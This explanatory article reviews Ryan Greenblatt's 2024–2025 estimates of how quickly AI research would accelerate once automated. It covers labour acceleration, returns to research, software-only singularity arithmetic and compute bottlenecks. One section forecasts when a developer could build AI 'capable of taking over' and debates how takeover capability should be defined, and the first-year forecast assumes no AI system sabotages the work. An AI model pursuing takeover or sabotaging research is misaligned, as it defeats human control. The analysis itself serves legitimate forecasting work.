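# Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how fast AI research would accelerate once automated, 2024–2025

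## What was Greenblatt estimating?

Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher who, in 2024 and 2025, published numerical estimates of how much faster AI would improve once AI systems did the research themselves. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and now works at METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do. The estimates appeared in interviews, including one with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and on the discussion forum LessWrong, in posts, comments and short informal notes called "quick takes". Many were rough guesses, as he acknowledged. He warned at the start of one argument from early 2025 that it was "a bit sloppy", and in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

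Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes two broad reasons AI systems improve: more computing power and better software. (Forethought is a research organisation that lists Greenblatt as an affiliate and board member.) GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was basically GPT-2 scaled up with more computing power, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Software covers the design of the model, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions added around the finished system. Greenblatt estimated the speed-up from AI doing software research. He left out AI help with chip design because hardware research takes longer to produce results.

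Even with that restriction, his numbers measure four different things:

- labour acceleration, meaning how much more useful a company's researchers become with AI help, expressed as if the same people worked some number of times faster;
- the speed-up of algorithmic progress, meaning how many times faster the company cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance;
- the overall speed-up, meaning how many times faster its AI systems improve from all causes, new chips included;
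- total progress in the first year after full automation, which is an amount and not a rate.

### Why five times the labour is not five times the progress

A hypothetical company, Alder, runs research projects that each last ten days. Staff spend five days choosing an idea, writing code and reading results, and five waiting while chips run the experiment. Alder then adopts an AI system that makes its staff five times faster. Their part of a project shrinks to one day, but the experiment still takes five, so a project now takes six days. If Alder learns as much from each project as before, its algorithmic progress is about 1.7 times faster.

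The overall speed-up is smaller still. Suppose two fifths of Alder's progress came from software and three fifths from buying more and better chips, the split Greenblatt assumed in late 2024 in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. The chips arrive no sooner than before, so Alder's overall speed-up is 0.4 × 1.7 + 0.6, or roughly 1.3. After twelve months at that pace, it has made about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate. At a fully automated company, each better AI system would change the speed of the next step, so an estimate of its first-year total has to add up a changing rate.

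Alder is a pessimistic example because its staff don't change how they work. People with five times as many working hours per experiment would design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. As one starting guess, Greenblatt suggests taking the square root of the labour acceleration. For Alder, this makes algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. He also expects the shortage of computing power to matter more as labour grows, so the fourth doubling of labour would speed up progress less than the first.

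In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with fewer researchers and much less time than today's, but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should expect one with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because extra labour could matter a great deal below today's level and much less above it.

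### Labour as the yardstick

Greenblatt defines an AI system as accelerating labour by a factor of Y if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees run Y times faster would. The baseline is a workforce with only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. Greenblatt lets the company spend as much on running its AI assistants as on salaries, and assumes that it uses the system widely and has had a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to build it into its work. Greenblatt calls a system that reaches a factor of three a "3x AI", and names systems with higher factors the same way.

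Although most people want to know about overall progress, Greenblatt measured labour acceleration because he wanted a way to specify levels of capability in discussions of misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The overall speed-up depends on a system's surroundings as well as its capability. If Alder had half as many chips for experiments, the same AI system would speed up Alder's progress less, but it would be no less capable and no safer. People also disagree about how tightly computing power limits research and how much progress comes from hardware, and those disagreements would affect any capability level defined by overall progress. Greenblatt concedes that labour acceleration excludes only some of these outside factors.

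Greenblatt also considered measuring AI systems by the length of task they can complete, in human working time. He doubted that task length would be the key variable and did not see how to measure it even in principle, whereas he thought labour acceleration was measurable. METR has since measured task length, and Greenblatt's 2026 forecasts rely heavily on it.

A commenter on the post found a problem with the definition. Companies rely heavily on other AI systems to generate training data and grade answers when they train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A company whose staff worked twice as fast, but who could not use earlier AI for those jobs, might not have built equally good models on the same budget, since the method might not work at all without that AI. If so, the definition as worded implies that whichever older model did the generating and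 grading had already more than doubled AI research labour, which was plainly not what Greenblatt meant.

Greenblatt replied that he meant AI speeding up work that employees might do or typically do, not every use of AI inside a training run. He admitted that this narrower definition was less precise. For the short term, he suggested tightening it by counting only research engineering and measuring the speedup in trials that compare people working with and without AI.

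The commenter answered that the definition could now fail in the other direction, because a low labour acceleration doesn't prove that AI is contributing little. An AI system might be mediocre at the things human researchers do but so good at mass-producing practice tasks for training that progress takes off while its measured labour acceleration stays below two. The commenter thought this unlikely soon and accepted the narrower version for the time being. One fix proposed in the thread is to count a system as having reached the level if it either doubles ordinary research labour or coincides with overall progress more than 1.5 times faster. This closes the gap but relies on overall progress, which Greenblatt had chosen labour to avoid.

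### Effective compute and full automation

Greenblatt measures total progress across hardware and software in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If Alder doubles its number of chips and also finds a training method that needs a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt takes the formal definition from the research group Epoch, which defines it as the increase in scale that would match a model's performance if nobody had improved the algorithms.

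The gains are so large that Greenblatt counts them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In June 2025, his median estimate for the first year after full automation was six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, if the company goes as fast as it can. In a post he introduced as more speculative than usual, he guessed that each order of magnitude might yield three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast, together with a gain in skill of a bit more than one standard deviation within a profession. One standard deviation is the step from the median practitioner to someone better than about 84% of colleagues. The estimate of six orders of magnitude does not mean that the AI would be a million times more intelligent.

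He also converts gains in effective compute into years of progress, using the rate at which effective compute ordinarily grows. Greenblatt estimates that it grows about fifteenfold a year from all sources, so a millionfold gain equals roughly five years of ordinary progress. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* puts the growth at roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate the same gain equals six years.

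The first-year estimate starts from full automation, which Greenblatt defines in the same June 2025 post. A company has fully automated its AI research if removing all but five or ten of the people doing it would slow progress by less than 5%, after a short time for adjustment. He keeps a few people because removing everyone could give odd results. For example, all research might stall because nobody was left to do some minor job that AI had not yet taken over, even if one person would have been enough to prevent any delay.

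The late-2024 post introduced a stronger milestone, which Greenblatt calls top-human-expert-dominating AI. This AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt originally required it to cost half as much as the experts, but he dropped that condition after noticing that it might undermine itself. Once AI outdid the experts, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other. The experts in the comparison have only AI tools from before 2023, because otherwise they could tie with the AI system by handing it the work.

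Greenblatt later wished he had listed full automation as a separate level in that post, probably somewhat below AI that beats experts at everything. Such an AI could do all of a company's research if cost were no object. But a system could run AI research while still being worse than people at, say, interpreting images, so forecasts for the two milestones are not interchangeable.

### When progress feeds on itself

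Even if full automation greatly speeds up AI research at first, progress could then accelerate or slow down. AI systems that do research make better AI systems, which do more and better research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. The balance between these effects is usually summarized by a number called r, the returns to research. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, explained r in early 2025, in reply to a quick take by Greenblatt and Mallen, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest reading, software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Gains in capability also count, after a speculative conversion into an equivalent number of copies.

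Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. Let the first doubling take twelve months. The next ones then depend on r:

- with r at 2, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months;
- with r at 0.5, they take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months.

When r is 0.5, each doubling of software requires four times the cumulative effort, but the AI workforce has only doubled its output, so the wait for the next doubling is twice as long. When r is 2, each doubling requires only about 1.4 times the cumulative effort from a workforce producing twice as much, so the wait shrinks by roughly 30%. When r is 1, every doubling takes twelve months. Values close to 1 make little difference at first. An r of 1.1 shortens each wait by about 6%, and an r of 0.9 lengthens it by about 8%. Davidson expects r itself to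 fall as software approaches physical limits, so neither pattern would continue unchanged.

A software-only singularity is the case where r is above 1 and progress accelerates through AI research labour alone, with the computing power used for AI development held fixed. If r never fell, the waits between doublings would shrink towards zero and software efficiency would become infinite within a few years, which is impossible, so Greenblatt sets a cut-off. He counts a software-only singularity only if the process yields more than 500 times the effective compute that the existing trend would give, which he equates to more than about five years of algorithmic progress. This fits his estimate at the time that algorithms were becoming three to four times more efficient each year, as 3.5 multiplied by itself five times is about 525. Greenblatt also uses "5 years" to mean five years of overall progress,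 which includes hardware and is a factor of about a million.

Greenblatt holds computing power fixed as a condition of the thought experiment, not as a forecast. A software-only singularity can be feasible in his sense even while companies keep buying chips as fast as they can.

Progress could be very fast even without the feedback loop. If r is below 1, automation could still produce one large burst of progress before slowing down. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore often prefer to ask whether a developer could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over before AI has raised the production of computing power more than tenfold above trend. In early 2025 Greenblatt put about 60% on that happening in practice, and roughly 50% on a software-only singularity being feasible. The order of events matters to them because a tenfold expansion would require new chip factories, which would take years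 to build, involve many other companies and governments, and make it fairly obvious to the world how powerful AI had become.

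## Could AI research accelerate itself without more computing power?

In early 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of a software-only singularity at roughly 50%, then raised it to "maybe" 60% by the end of the same comment thread. The thread began when a commenter on the quick take by Greenblatt and Mallen asked why they expected so much from software alone. Greenblatt answered with a calculation based on how fast the field's inputs had grown. Correcting an error in the calculation brought the result just below the threshold for acceleration, but his estimate still rose because he had also underestimated how much algorithmic progress improves the AI systems doing the research.

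### The first calculation

Greenblatt started from three growth rates for large language models. Each year, algorithms were becoming 3 to 4 times more efficient and hardware was growing about fourfold. Staff numbers had roughly tripled each year, but he thought average quality had fallen, so he counted this as a doubling of labour. Twice as many people usually achieve less than the same people working twice as fast, so he raised 2 to the power of 0.7 and got labour growth of 1.6 times a year.

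He then estimated how much labour and computing power each contribute to research output. From "some guesses and some poll questions", he judged that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. This fits what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, with research output proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. The result depends heavily on the weight of 0.4, which has little evidence behind it. Another commenter asked who had answered the polls, and worried that surveys would over-represent the kinds of research where labour counts for most, because those employ the most people.

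On these figures, research inputs grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3 times a year, while algorithms improved about 3.5 times. Greenblatt divided 3.5 by 2.3 to get a constant of 1.52. Doubling labour alone multiplies research output by 2^0.6, also about 1.52, so he concluded that doubling labour would multiply algorithmic progress by 1.52 × 1.52, or 2.3. Because 2.3 is more than 2, progress seemed able to accelerate itself. He warned that the answer was very sensitive, and that a slowdown of 3 times instead of 2.5 would cut the 2.3 to 1.56, though his formula gives about 2.0 in that case.

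A commenter called Deep, who had worked through the argument with the AI model Claude, found a more basic problem. The constant of 1.52 depends on measuring growth by the year. Measuring the same growth rates over six months gives a constant of 1.23, and doubling labour then multiplies progress by only 1.87. The choice of a doubling is also arbitrary. With the yearly constant, ten times the labour gives about six times the progress, so the test is met for a doubling but not for a tenfold increase.

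Deep's repair was to compare rates of growth. In a year when research inputs grew 2.3 times, they doubled 1.2 times, and software, growing 3.5 times, doubled 1.8 times. Each doubling of all inputs therefore brought about 1.5 doublings of software. In a software-only singularity, though, only labour grows, and a doubling of labour counts as just 0.6 of a doubling of all inputs. The corrected ratio, which plays the role of r, is:

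0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns yearly multiples into growth rates. A ratio of 0.9 means progress gradually slows. The ratio is 0.99 if algorithms improve fourfold a year and 0.79 if they improve threefold. Greenblatt accepted the correction and marked his old method as wrong.

### Why the estimate still rose

Deep's formula treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of AI labour. Greenblatt had made nearly the same assumption after a separate calculation. He guessed that a twofold algorithmic improvement was about as hard to find as a 2.4-fold cut in the cost of running a model of fixed ability. A cheaper model is also somewhat faster. After discounting for the inefficiency of many copies working in parallel, he found that AI labour grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and he raised the exponent to 1.1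 to account for a few other gains. With that exponent, the corrected ratio would be 0.99.

Davidson objected that this counted cheaper and faster AI workers but hardly counted smarter ones. A better training method lets a developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and each copy of that model does more useful research. Davidson estimated that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of AI labour. Greenblatt put this estimate into Deep's formula, which doubled the numerator and gave about 1.8. At that value, each doubling of software would take roughly a quarter less time than the one before.

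The change matters more than any other in the thread, and it rests on an uncertain conversion. Even with the square, the ratio would fall below 1 if the weight on computing power were above about 0.6 instead of 0.4.

Davidson also made a smaller point for each side. The number of experiments near the scale of the best models had probably not grown, because those models had grown as fast as the hardware. If so, past gains had depended less on computing power than Greenblatt assumed, which suggests that labour is more productive. On the other side, computing power might become more important as it became scarce relative to labour.

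They also disagreed about how badly research suffers when people work in parallel. Davidson preferred an exponent of 0.4 to Greenblatt's 0.7. Greenblatt replied that 0.4 would make 1,000 average researchers only as productive as one researcher running 16 times faster, which he found implausible. He accepted 0.4 as possible for smaller changes in staff numbers, for which his own median was 0.55. He then suspected, though he was "not totally sure", that Davidson's exponent also included compute bottlenecks, which would mean they were estimating different quantities.

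Davidson thought Greenblatt should, on balance, raise his probability. Greenblatt raised it by only ten points because he also accepted Davidson's argument that r would fall as software approached its limits.

### Davidson's estimate of r

Davidson's own estimate of r had a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He derived an initial figure from data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, then adjusted it five times.

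| What Davidson took into account | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's data on training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run, such as better prompting | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Steeper diminishing returns over time | 1.2 |

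The first adjustment accounts for smarter AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of software, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5; Davidson chose 2.

Davidson cut r from 3 to 1.7 because growing hardware has made it easier for researchers to find improvements in the past. Each time companies built bigger clusters of chips, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. On fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out. To estimate the effect, Davidson compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. He therefore multiplied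 r by 9/16. The same cut would reduce Greenblatt's 1.8 to about 1.0, so whether progress accelerates could depend on how far the image-recognition figures apply to language models.

For the last step, Davidson assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its physical limits and that r would fall linearly to zero at that point, losing 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress. He first calculated a loss of 1.02 by 2030, which would have left r at about 0.7, but then settled on a loss of 0.5. His comment has a placeholder where the reason for the change should be, but the smaller loss matches his other inputs. At the rate he cited, one order of magnitude every two years, software would gain about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which would reduce r by about 0.5.

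Greenblatt started from a higher r because language models seemed to be improving faster than computer vision had, and he saw less need for some of the downward adjustments. He admitted that he was "just eyeballing" the rate of progress. Vision researchers have better records of costs and results, but findings from vision may not apply to language models, whose developers keep their staff numbers and training costs largely private.

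Based partly on the history of semiconductors, he also expected r to stay high for longer and then drop sharply near the limit. He didn't think the limit was close. If the human brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, one Nvidia H100 chip could run about ten human-level AI systems at the brain's efficiency, and he thought AI could become far more efficient than the brain.

In August 2025, Forethought kept Davidson's median and range and estimated a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up, at least at first. This is close to Greenblatt's figure but is a weaker claim. Davidson asked only whether r would be above 1 when AI first takes over the research, while Greenblatt's 500-fold threshold also requires the acceleration to last.

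### Could AI develop much better research taste?

Another commenter argued that AI could become far better at what researchers call taste, which covers choosing ideas and experiments, reading the literature and interpreting results. The commenter guessed that the best human researchers have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, even though the two groups have nearly the same brains, genes and years of experience. If such small differences matter so much, humans are probably far from the limit of taste. An AI with enough taste could learn from existing experiments what others would have to run new ones to discover.

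The commenter describes a feedback loop in which each doubling of taste helps the AI reach the next one sooner. Even if gains in taste could not sustain the loop alone, they might do so when combined with the gains from cheaper and faster AI.

Greenblatt agreed that this could raise the returns. He suggested that AI labour might grow as algorithmic efficiency to the power of 1.3, rather than the power of about 1 he had used earlier. This change alone would raise Deep's 0.9 to about 1.2. He thought taste might be tricky to train, but saw a promising method in having AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than a person could practise on, and then using the predictions to skip experiments with foreseeable outcomes. He had no strong view of how large the effect would be.

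The variation in taste among people is decent evidence that much better taste is possible. It is weaker evidence about how much research each improvement would take, which r depends on.

### Objections from the historical record

The commenter whose question prompted Greenblatt's calculation doubted that AI research could accelerate without more computing power, because hardware, spending and algorithms had always grown together. Hardware had always grown more slowly than algorithms, but the commenter considered that difference part of the trend and saw no reason to expect it to widen. The commenter also saw no reason for the trend to break when AI becomes capable of taking over.

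Greenblatt's calculation addresses this. If labour contributed enough to past progress, a huge increase in labour could keep progress going even without more hardware. But historical growth rates cannot show how much labour contributed, because labour and computing power rose together. He therefore had to base the weight of 0.4 on opinions about what researchers would do with fewer chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same difficulty, that existing estimates of r may credit software with gains that were possible only because computing power was rising. Its example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. If so, r would be lower than the record suggests when computing power is fixed or growing slowly. Davidson tried to account for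 this with the 9/16 adjustment. The paper also notes that the estimates measure the cost of training AI, and that nobody knows whether research into reducing the cost of running it yields similar returns.

Other reasonable inputs can change the answer completely. Each year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7 times and its staff about 2.3 times, while language-model algorithms became about 3 times more efficient. The two inputs can be weighted by their shares of research spending, which gives computing power roughly two thirds of the weight. Deep's formula then gives an r of about 0.3, and doubling it for smarter AI still gives only about 0.6. These inputs omit academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise r.

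Experiments could provide evidence that the record lacks. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. It could also test how often methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though that would require enough chips for a large run. In the thread, Greenblatt hoped that Epoch would study language models in detail using companies' own figures for staff, experiments and algorithmic gains, but he thought the companies were unlikely to share them.

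### What economists found in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which researchers find further improvements. The direct effect is usually well below 1%, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Better algorithms also have an indirect effect by making better AI, which helps with the research. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, progress accelerates with no growth in human labour or computing power. In the simplest version of the model, this condition is the same as r being above 1.

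Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate for current AI, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since the launch of coding agents. The feedback loop is therefore too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

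The 9% estimate doesn't refute Greenblatt's 60%, which concerns a company whose AI does all the research. The 9% comes from a period when people still did much of that work, and fuller automation could strengthen the feedback loop. Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the economists involved, also wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the estimate's calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

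*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether an improvement grows or fades as it passes from one generation of AI to the next. In the model, the speed of progress is an unreliable guide to whether the loop is strong enough, because self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without it if researchers are productive. Improvements shared between companies can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is, whereas Greenblatt's calculation treats the field as one developer. Rising research difficulty can later end self-amplification, much as Davidson expects r to fall.

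### AI capable of taking over, without a chip boom

In the quick take by Greenblatt and Mallen, Greenblatt also estimated that if AI that beats top human experts arrives before 2040, there is about a 75% chance that a leading developer could feasibly build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise the production of computing power more than tenfold above trend. He put the chance of this actually happening at about 60%. The figures are close because expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer that could do without it probably would. The quick take leaves unclear whether the 60% is also conditional on expert-beating AI arriving before 2040. If it is, the two figures imply about an 80% chance that developers take this route if it is feasible.

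AI counts as capable of taking over if it and some reasonable coalition of allies, such as its developer or a foreign adversary, would have more than a 25% chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. One commenter pointed out that a company or country with today's AI might already qualify, because a guarantee that no rival would ever have powerful AI is such a large advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic and offered another, under which AI qualifies once human-controlled institutions could no longer prevent a takeover through plausible action over a few months. The commenter doubted that this solved the problem, because it was hard to see what would stop China if no other country could build powerful AI. Greenblatt had warned from the start that he might change the numbers after thinking more about what a takeover requires.

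This 60% is a forecast of what developers will do, with chip purchases allowed, whereas the 60% for a software-only singularity concerns only what is feasible on fixed computing power. The forecast could come true even if a software-only singularity is not feasible, because ordinary progress might be fast enough, a new algorithm might lead to a series of easy gains, or a developer might buy many more of the chips that existing factories can make. In early 2025 AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and switching the rest to AI would not count towards the tenfold increase. The forecast could also fail even if a software-only singularity is feasible, because it might be too slow to compete with a rival that was also expanding chip production.

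## How much faster would AI progress go?

In late 2024, Greenblatt guessed that an AI system as useful to a company as tripling its researchers' speed would make overall AI progress about 1.6 times faster. A system as useful as ten times the labour would make progress about 3.2 times faster, and AI that beats top human experts at everything, perhaps 15 times faster. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives these guesses and shows the arithmetic for the threefold case.

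### From faster labour to faster progress

Staff who run three times as fast add two units of labour to the one the company already had. Greenblatt takes a quarter off the extra two because computing power limits what they can do, which leaves 1.5 and makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. With software at two fifths of overall progress, as before, the overall speed-up is:

2/5 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.6

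The deduction is a judgement, but it makes little difference here. Greenblatt gives 1.8 with no deduction and 1.4 with a deduction of half. With ten times the labour, the same two assumptions give 4.6 and 2.8. His own figure is 3.2, which implies a deduction of about 39%. He compares the deduction to income tax, with higher rates in higher brackets. On his figures, the first two extra units of labour lose 25% of their value and the next seven lose about 43%.

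The post's alternative square-root rule gives overall speed-ups of only 1.3 and 1.9, which cuts the gain in the tenfold case by more than half.

The figure of 15 has a weaker basis. Greenblatt took it from rough calculations he had seen, and called the true effect "very unclear". If software still accounts for two fifths of progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 36 times faster for overall progress to be 15 times faster. Under the square-root rule, that would take nearly 1,300 times the labour, but he estimated that such AI would accelerate labour by a factor of perhaps more than 30.

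### Fifteen thousand workers at sixty times human speed

In 2025 Greenblatt built an estimate for full automation from its parts. He supposed that a company spends a sixth of its computing power on running AI researchers, and that this buys the equivalent of a million workers as good as the best human scientists and engineers. Much of that million takes the form of speed. He multiplied four advantages over people:

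- 3 for working around the clock;
- 5 for thinking and writing faster;
- 2 for better coordination, since copies of an AI can start from the same context and divide a task that people could not share efficiently;
- 2 for varying the effort on each step, for example by handing easy steps to a smaller, faster model.

The product is 60, so the company has about 15,000 AI workers, each running at 60 times human speed.

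Greenblatt assumed 3,000 human researchers who achieve as much as 600 of the very best, which makes the AI workforce 25 times larger. To discount for parallel work, he raised 25 to the power of 0.55, which gives 5.9. He multiplied this by the AIs' speed advantage of 60 to get about 350 times the labour. He then gave labour and computing power equal weight in producing research, which means taking the square root of 350, or about 19. He said this roughly matched his median of 15 for the initial speed-up of algorithmic progress.

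The estimate depends most on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt lowered it from his usual 0.6 to 0.5 because returns should worsen as labour increases. The estimated speedup is 19 times at 0.5, but would be 34 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. Lowering the weight to 0.4 reduces the estimate as much as cutting the number of AI workers by a factor of ten. The AI workers' speed multiplies the labour total by 60, while their greater number multiplies it by only 5.9. Running them takes chips away from experiments, but this has little effect, since losing a sixth of those chips lowers the estimate from 19 to about 17.

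Forethought's researchers used a similar formula in 2025 and got a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Greenblatt's estimate of 15 is well inside that range.

### Progress in the first year

Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year was six orders of magnitude, or about five years of progress. He gave a one-in-four chance of less than 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about two years of progress, and a one-in-four chance of more than 12.

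The forecast assumes that full automation arrives around 2029, with a training run of 10^29 operations, and that software progress hasn't slowed much before then. It also assumes that the company goes as fast as it can, no person or AI system sabotages the work, and computing power grows 3.5 times during the year.

Greenblatt expected progress to accelerate at first and then slow down, and his figures suggest that the slowdown comes early. In 2025 effective compute was growing by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a little over half an order of magnitude coming from hardware and the rest from software. At 15 times the normal speed for a full year, software alone would gain about ten orders of magnitude, far above his median of six. This comparison is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but he also told 80,000 Hours in an interview that most of the first year's progress might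 come in the first six months.

The slowdown comes from the limits of software, which he put at perhaps 12 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated company. A human brain performs something like 10^24 operations in a lifetime, so an AI that needs 10^29 to get slightly past human level could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before matching the brain. He guessed that methods better than the brain's might add nine more. He meant that a developer using 10^24 operations could build something as capable as 10^33 operations would produce with methods only as efficient as the brain's. He did not mean that anyone could train a human-level AI with 10^15 operations, about one second's work for an H100 chip. His upper-quartile estimate of 12 orders of magnitude in a year would therefore cover nearly all the improvement he thought possible.

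Greenblatt described six orders of magnitude as two jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The comparison is loose, as he admitted, because nobody has seen what such a jump does to an AI that already matches the best professionals.

### Which numbers changed?

Greenblatt has given similar estimates in several places, and the numbers look less consistent than they are.

| Where | What the number measures | Estimate |
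|---|---|---|
| Late-2024 post | Overall speed-up from expert-beating AI | about 15 |
| 80,000 Hours interview, 2025 | Initial speed-up of algorithmic progress | 10 to 50, median about 20 |
| Written calculation, 2025 | Initial speed-up of algorithmic progress | median 15 |
| 80,000 Hours interview, 2025 | First-year total | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude |
| Written forecast, 2025 | First-year total | median 6 orders of magnitude |
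| Interview with Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | First-year total | 4 to 5 years of AI progress |

The two figures of 15 measure different things. If software accounts for two fifths of progress, making algorithmic progress 15 times faster makes overall progress only 6.6 times faster. Greenblatt's own 2025 estimate was therefore much lower than the one he had relayed in 2024, although the 2024 figure was for a somewhat more capable AI.

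The estimates of 20 and 15 are in the same unit and use nearly the same inputs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt assumed 20,000 AI workers at 50 times human speed, compared with a company equivalent to 200 to 400 top researchers. His favourite version of the model then gave a speed-up of about 50, which he found too extreme and cut to 20 "or a bit lower". He didn't state the weights he had used, but applying the method from his written calculation to these inputs gives roughly 40 to 50 with an exponent of 0.6 on labour and 20 to 25 with an exponent of 0.5. Lowering that exponent, as he did in the written calculation, therefore has a similar effect to the cut he made by instinct in the interview.

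The first-year totals hardly changed either. In the interview he called his five or six orders of magnitude "algorithmic progress", but said they allowed for growth in computing power, so they measure the same quantity as the written forecast. In August 2026, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median of "four or five years of AI progress in a single year". He also said that five years of AI progress would take about eight years of algorithmic progress. The two figures describe the same progress in different units. Hardware normally supplies much of the growth in effective compute, but it can supply only a little in a single year, so software has to make up the difference. On his 2025 growth rates, that comes to slightly more than eight years of software work.

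Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that his pessimistic estimate, the 25th percentile, was plausibly "just barely faster" than existing progress, whereas his written forecast put it at two years of progress in one. The difference may reflect a real change of view.

### The compute bottleneck

All of these estimates use a formula in which more labour always helps. With equal weights, 350 times the labour gives 19 times the progress, and 35,000 times would give nearly 190. Critics doubt that research works this way. In a LessWrong exchange with Greenblatt about AI short of full automation, one commenter argued that methods found in small experiments often fail in large ones, that companies can run only a few large ones, and that their chips already run day and night. The commenter added that if engineers' time were the real constraint, companies with so much money would already have hired more. Greenblatt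 replied that no company can hire good engineers who cost almost nothing and work ten times faster without sleeping. Engineers also make each experiment cheaper.

Economists describe this dispute using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing power. At 1, the formula is the one Greenblatt used, and above 1, labour can easily replace computing power. With equal weights and 350 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.8 would reduce the speed-up from 19-fold to about 7-fold. An elasticity of 0.5 would reduce it to just under 2-fold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it past 2-fold. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that a speed-up of only 2-fold or 3-fold was plausible, though near the bottom of his range.

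*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a first empirical estimate of how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. The result depends on what counts as an experiment. In the baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity of substitution is close to 0, meaning that one can hardly replace the other. The data on research computing power and wages are thin, so neither result is firm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reviews the evidence and finds it unclear whether experiments must grow in this way.

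Greenblatt sees some sign that they don't. He told Patel that companies had kept their models smaller than they could have, partly to fit in more rounds of training and learn faster. He cited prices as evidence. By his recollection, GPT-4 cost about $30 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos costs about $50. But he also gave other reasons for the small models, including large training runs that had gone badly, and those failures support the critics.

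Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can lack the computing power to run its AI researchers or train the improved system at the end, as well as to do experiments. Greenblatt's formula covers experiments and his inputs allow for running the researchers, but he has no separate term for a shortage in the final training run.

### Amdahl's law

A related objection is that tasks AI cannot speed up would limit overall progress. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, applies the rule to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that AI research would go 25 times faster once AI outperforms the best human researchers,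 250 times faster once it is vastly better than they are, and 2,000 times faster at superintelligence.

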